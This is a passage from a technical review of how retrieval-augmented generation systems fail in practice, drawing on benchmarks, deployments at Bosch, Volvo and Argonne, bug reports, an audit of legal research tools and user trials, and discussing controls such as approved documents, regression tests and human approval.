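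Conflicting documents are mostly absent from these benchmarks, partly because experts worked to keep them out. Reviewers of LABBench2's literature questions had to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer. This makes the scoring fair but excludes cases like the superseded manual that gives 90 N·m. DesignQA uses a single year's rulebook, so adding an older edition would be an easy way to test such cases. Of the tests in earlier sections, the software questions of Stuhlmann and colleagues address revisions most directly, and RefusalBench includes contradictory passages. PaperQA2 has also searched for contradictions between biology papers. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper across 93 papers, and experts confirmed 70% of these contradictions.

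Unanswerable questions are also rare. LitQA2 has some, and the Minecraft benchmark tests refusals much more thoroughly, but every question in ManuRAG has an official solution. DesignQA even discourages caution by instructing the model, for drawings with printed dimensions, to assume that any dimension not shown complies with the rules. A model that made the same assumption in maintenance work would take a missing asset record to mean that nothing special applies to pump P-204B.

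## Evidence from systems in use

In a benchmark, researchers choose the questions and know the answers, but people who use a working system ask whatever they need to know, sometimes about material that isn't in the collection. Evidence about working systems comes from case reports, bug records, outside audits and user trials. Case reports describe how a single system fails and are usually written by the people who built it. Bug records cover many systems but contain only faults that someone noticed and reported. Auditors can measure an error rate because they choose the questions and check every answer. A user trial can show whether people work faster or better with the system.

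### Seven failure points

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drew on three systems. Doctoral students at Deakin University in Australia used one to review papers, and a course with 200 students was piloting another that answered questions about 38 pieces of teaching material. The third was an experiment with 1,000 biomedical questions and 4,017 papers. Their failure points roughly follow the pipeline:

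1. The documents don't contain the answer, but the system gives one anyway.
2. The passage with the answer ranks too low for the search to return it.
3. The search returns the passage, but it doesn't reach the context.
4. The context contains the answer, but the generator fails to extract it.
5. The answer ignores the requested format, such as a table.
6. The answer is too general or too specific for the user.
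7. The answer leaves out information that was in the context.

The list omits outdated documents and text damaged by a parser. It also gives no frequencies, so a plant can use it as a checklist but not to decide where to start.

A plant can test a RAG system before launch with questions written from its own manuals, but reports from industry suggest that such tests miss some failures. Barnett and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that developers can't foresee users' questions and so can validate a RAG system only while it is in operation.

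### A maintenance chatbot at Bosch

*SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that has run on a Bosch production line for eight months. Maintenance staff describe a fault, and the system searches records of earlier faults. A language model first extracts details from the staff member's message, such as the station, component, error code and symptom. The software then compares these with each record, using exact matching for codes and embeddings for descriptions.

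Experts set the weights at 0.40 for the symptom, 0.15 each for the component and error code, and 0.10 each for the station, process and production line. Exact matching can distinguish P-204A from P-204B. But if a record has all six fields, the wrong component lowers its score by only 0.15, so a similar fault on the wrong pump could still rank high.

Before deployment, the researchers tested the system on 26 questions with known source documents. It ranked the right document first for 25 of them, compared with 16 for a vector-based pipeline. An expert scored both sets of answers to 23 of the questions, giving the system 84.1% of the available points and the vector-based pipeline 44.9%. The vector-based pipeline had the right document among its first three results for 24 of the 26 questions, so failure to find the document probably doesn't explain most of the difference in scores.

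By April 2026, the chatbot had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 of the flagged answers were wrong, which is 3.75% of the total. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining 96.25% an upper bound on accuracy, because nobody checked the unflagged answers. The true error rate is probably well above 3.75%, since the system's answers lost about 16% of the points in the earlier test. Bosch also wants the chatbot to help inexperienced staff, who are least able to recognise a wrong answer.

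Experts could get a better estimate by reviewing a random 200 of the 10,135 unflagged answers. If they found ten wrong, the overall error rate would be about 8.5%.

The plant's dashboard also shows whether a poor answer arose because nobody had loaded the station's records or because the system couldn't match the question to any earlier fault. In a published screenshot, failed matches account for up to 72 questions per station and missing records for up to 12. These counts help the plant's IT team decide whether to add records or correct existing ones.

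### Documents and tables at Volvo

Tran and Larsson (2026) built a prototype for Volvo Group in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Sustainable Material Data Handling in Automotive Value Chain*. The prototype searches 1,390 documents, mostly company standards and environmental product declarations, and five database tables of material properties. About 69% of the table cells are empty.

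In a test with questions written by a language model, the share of questions with at least one relevant chunk in the first ten results fell from 60.4% to 46.7% as the collection grew from 88 documents to 1,390. A pilot with a few dozen manuals can therefore overstate how well a pipeline will work on the whole archive.

With all the documents loaded, the share was 55.2% for questions about documents and 39.7% for questions about tables. The table result depended heavily on how the software wrote each row. Writing rows as full sentences produced the 39.7%, while JSON, which did well in a test of how models read tables, produced 21.7%. Adjusting the search later raised the overall share to 59.4%.

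These figures may be somewhat low. For each document question, only one chunk counted as correct, even if another contained the same information. Many of the standards have English and Swedish versions side by side, which makes such duplicates likely.

Four employees with different jobs also tried the prototype in sessions of about 30 minutes. They repeatedly asked for data that wasn't in the collection. The prototype usually handled these requests well, but sometimes failed to detect that the data was missing. The generated questions couldn't have revealed this problem, because the language model wrote each one from data in the collection.

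### What the logs leave out

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) studied 2,174 exchanges with a support assistant for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Like RAGLog, their software looks in the logs for the source of a failure. It also checks whether the missing information exists anywhere in the collection, to distinguish search failures from gaps that someone has to fill by writing documentation.

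Improvements to the software reduced the share of failures with no identifiable cause from 41.4% to 14.2%, but an identified cause can still be wrong. Three experts labelled 150 exchanges, and the software's results matched their labels on 108 before a round of tuning and on 123 after it.

The project needed those experts because a log records the question, the retrieved passages and the system's answer, but not the correct answer. Support tickets weren't a reliable source of correct answers either, since a ticket marked as complete didn't reliably mean the problem had been solved.

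The published evidence is also subject to selection bias. The Bosch and Argonne reports come largely from employees of the organisations that run the systems, and companies have little reason to publish pilots they abandoned. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, partly because they saw little research on how companies use RAG.

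### Bug records from ten open-source systems

Open-source developers discuss faults publicly, which gives a less selective record. *Configuring RAG Systems* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 654 reported problems with settings in ten systems, including RAGFlow, LightRAG and GraphRAG. About 73% came from faults in the software and 27% from users' mistakes.

In 86% of the reports, the system crashed, a stage stopped with an error, or the software ignored a setting. Only 11% concerned poor answers, and the other 3% concerned speed or resource use. Wrong answers could still be common, because they are harder to notice than crashes. A technician who believes an incorrect torque value of 85 N·m has no reason to file a report. The researchers also kept only closed reports with enough evidence to infer a cause, which excludes unexplained faults.

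In 33% of the reports, the problem appeared at a different stage from the one where it began. In these cases, it was most often a mistake in the initial set-up that became visible only during indexing or generation.

In report 144 for Obsidian Copilot, a note-taking assistant, a user selected a mode called "Active Note", expecting the language model to receive the whole note. The mode searched the note for passages similar to the question and passed on only those. The model gave a poor answer because it lacked context. The problem therefore appeared at the generation stage, although it began with a retrieval setting. A technician who selected the pump manual in a similar mode could get Table 12 without its footnote and blame the language model for the missing 10%.

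The paper also reports that faults in the software took up to 2.83 times as long to resolve when the cause and the symptom were far apart. The median was 165.2 hours when they were at least two stages apart and 58.5 hours otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues tried five cut-offs for distance, found a significant difference with two, and reported the one with the larger ratio. Resolution time also didn't rise steadily with distance. Across all the reports, the median was 357.2 hours at three stages apart but 47.1 hours at four. The figures measure calendar time, including days when nobody worked on the problem.

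### An audit of legal research tools

An audit can give an error rate, unlike users' flags or bug reports. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that answer legal questions from large document collections. The tools' makers had advertised them with phrases like "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, publicly registered 202 questions before the test so they couldn't pick questions later to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. They entered each question by hand and scored every answer themselves. A separate scorer labeled a sample of 48 answers and chose the same label 85.4% of the time (κ = 0.77).

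They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Incomplete answers include refusals and answers without proper citations. The figures are percentages, and the last column leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
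| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it often failed to give a full answer.

The types of error these tools made are more relevant to engineering than their error rates, which don't carry over. The rates describe products from spring 2024, and legal questions often have no single right answer, while a question about a torque value usually does. Between 23% and 38% of each tool's hallucinations involved a source that didn't apply, for example because a later court had overruled it or it came from the wrong jurisdiction. The equivalent at a plant is relying on a superseded manual or a manual for another pump.

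In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about vehicle searches as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. A maintenance system would make the same mistake if it recommended a torque of 90 N·m and cited the bulletin that withdrew that value.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first and then suppresses citations to cases marked as no longer valid. That would hide the source when a reader most needs to check it. This is another reason for a plant to remove superseded manuals before the search instead of only filtering them out of the citations.

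Longer answers may also contain more errors because they have more statements that could be false, and they leave users more text to check. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Outside audits depend partly on vendors for access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to use its Westlaw tool and granted access only after the researchers published their first results.

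A comparable independent audit of an engineering product is hard to find. The closest equivalent seems to be a test by UpCodes (2025), a company that sells an assistant for questions about building codes. Its product scored 93% on 43 questions, more than twice the score of the best general chatbot in the test. However, the company ran the test itself, although one of its product pages calls what appears to be the same test "independent". The expert who scored the answers also knew which tool had written each one. The sample is so small that, even with unbiased scoring, 40 correct answers out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 98%.

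### Trials with people at work

*AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI assistant at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. Staff manage equipment and work orders in an old system with cryptic database fields and screens that experts reach by memorised codes. The assistant searches vendor manuals, database descriptions and internal procedures, and its answers link directly to the right screen.

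Nine people did tasks with and without the system. With it, the median time fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, and the number of people who finished without asking an expert rose from five to seven. On a separate set of 20 answers, reviewers accepted the sources for 16, compared with 12 for the manual method. The last two differences could easily be chance (p-values of 0.32 and 0.17). The time saving is large, but if the same people did the same tasks twice, practice could explain part of it. Finishing faster also doesn't prove that the result is correct, since a technician who accepts 85 N·m without checking the threads will be quicker than one who checks.

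Random assignment would give stronger evidence. The registered plan for *AI Advice Depth and Breadth in Technical Customer Support* randomly assigns technicians to different versions of a chatbot. Each version offers one or three suggestions, drawn from either the faulty system alone or all related systems. The technicians then rate the advice. Their ratings could show which version they find more useful, but testing whether the advice is correct would also require recording whether each repair worked.

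### Approved documents, repeated tests and sign-off

Companies in regulated industries often restrict the search to documents that a responsible person has approved. This should keep the old 90 N·m manual out of the index, but it doesn't stop the generator from misreading a current one. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and nearly half of its complete answers were still hallucinated. One answer reversed the cited article's account of a federal appeals court's ruling on gun ownership. The narrow collection also helps explain why so many of the tool's answers were incomplete. The three products differ in other ways, so the audit can't isolate the effect of an approved collection.

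A second control is to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update. At Ontario Power Generation, new documents first go into a separate copy of the index. Staff run the same questions on it each time, look for duplicates, missing metadata and chunks of unusual length, and release the update only if it passes. Mercier and colleagues report that updates introduced fewer faults as a result, but give no figures.

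Like a random sample of pages, a random set of questions can miss a rare fault. A plant should add questions it knows are difficult, such as the bolt torque for P-204B, where any answer other than 76.5 N·m would block the update. Scores can also change by chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. When Jiang and colleagues tuned their diagnostic software, they included "null edits" as a control to avoid mistaking random variation for an improvement.

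The third control is human approval. At Argonne, support staff must approve each drafted reply to a ticket, and documentation owners must approve each change to their documentation. No change had passed that review when the paper appeared, so the paper's evidence that the changes help comes from offline experiments.

Approval catches errors only if the reviewer can detect them. Like an LLM judge, a reviewer needs the original page and the asset record as well as the retrieved text. A plant could test its reviewers by adding answers with known errors to their queue and counting how many they approve, before anyone acts on those answers.
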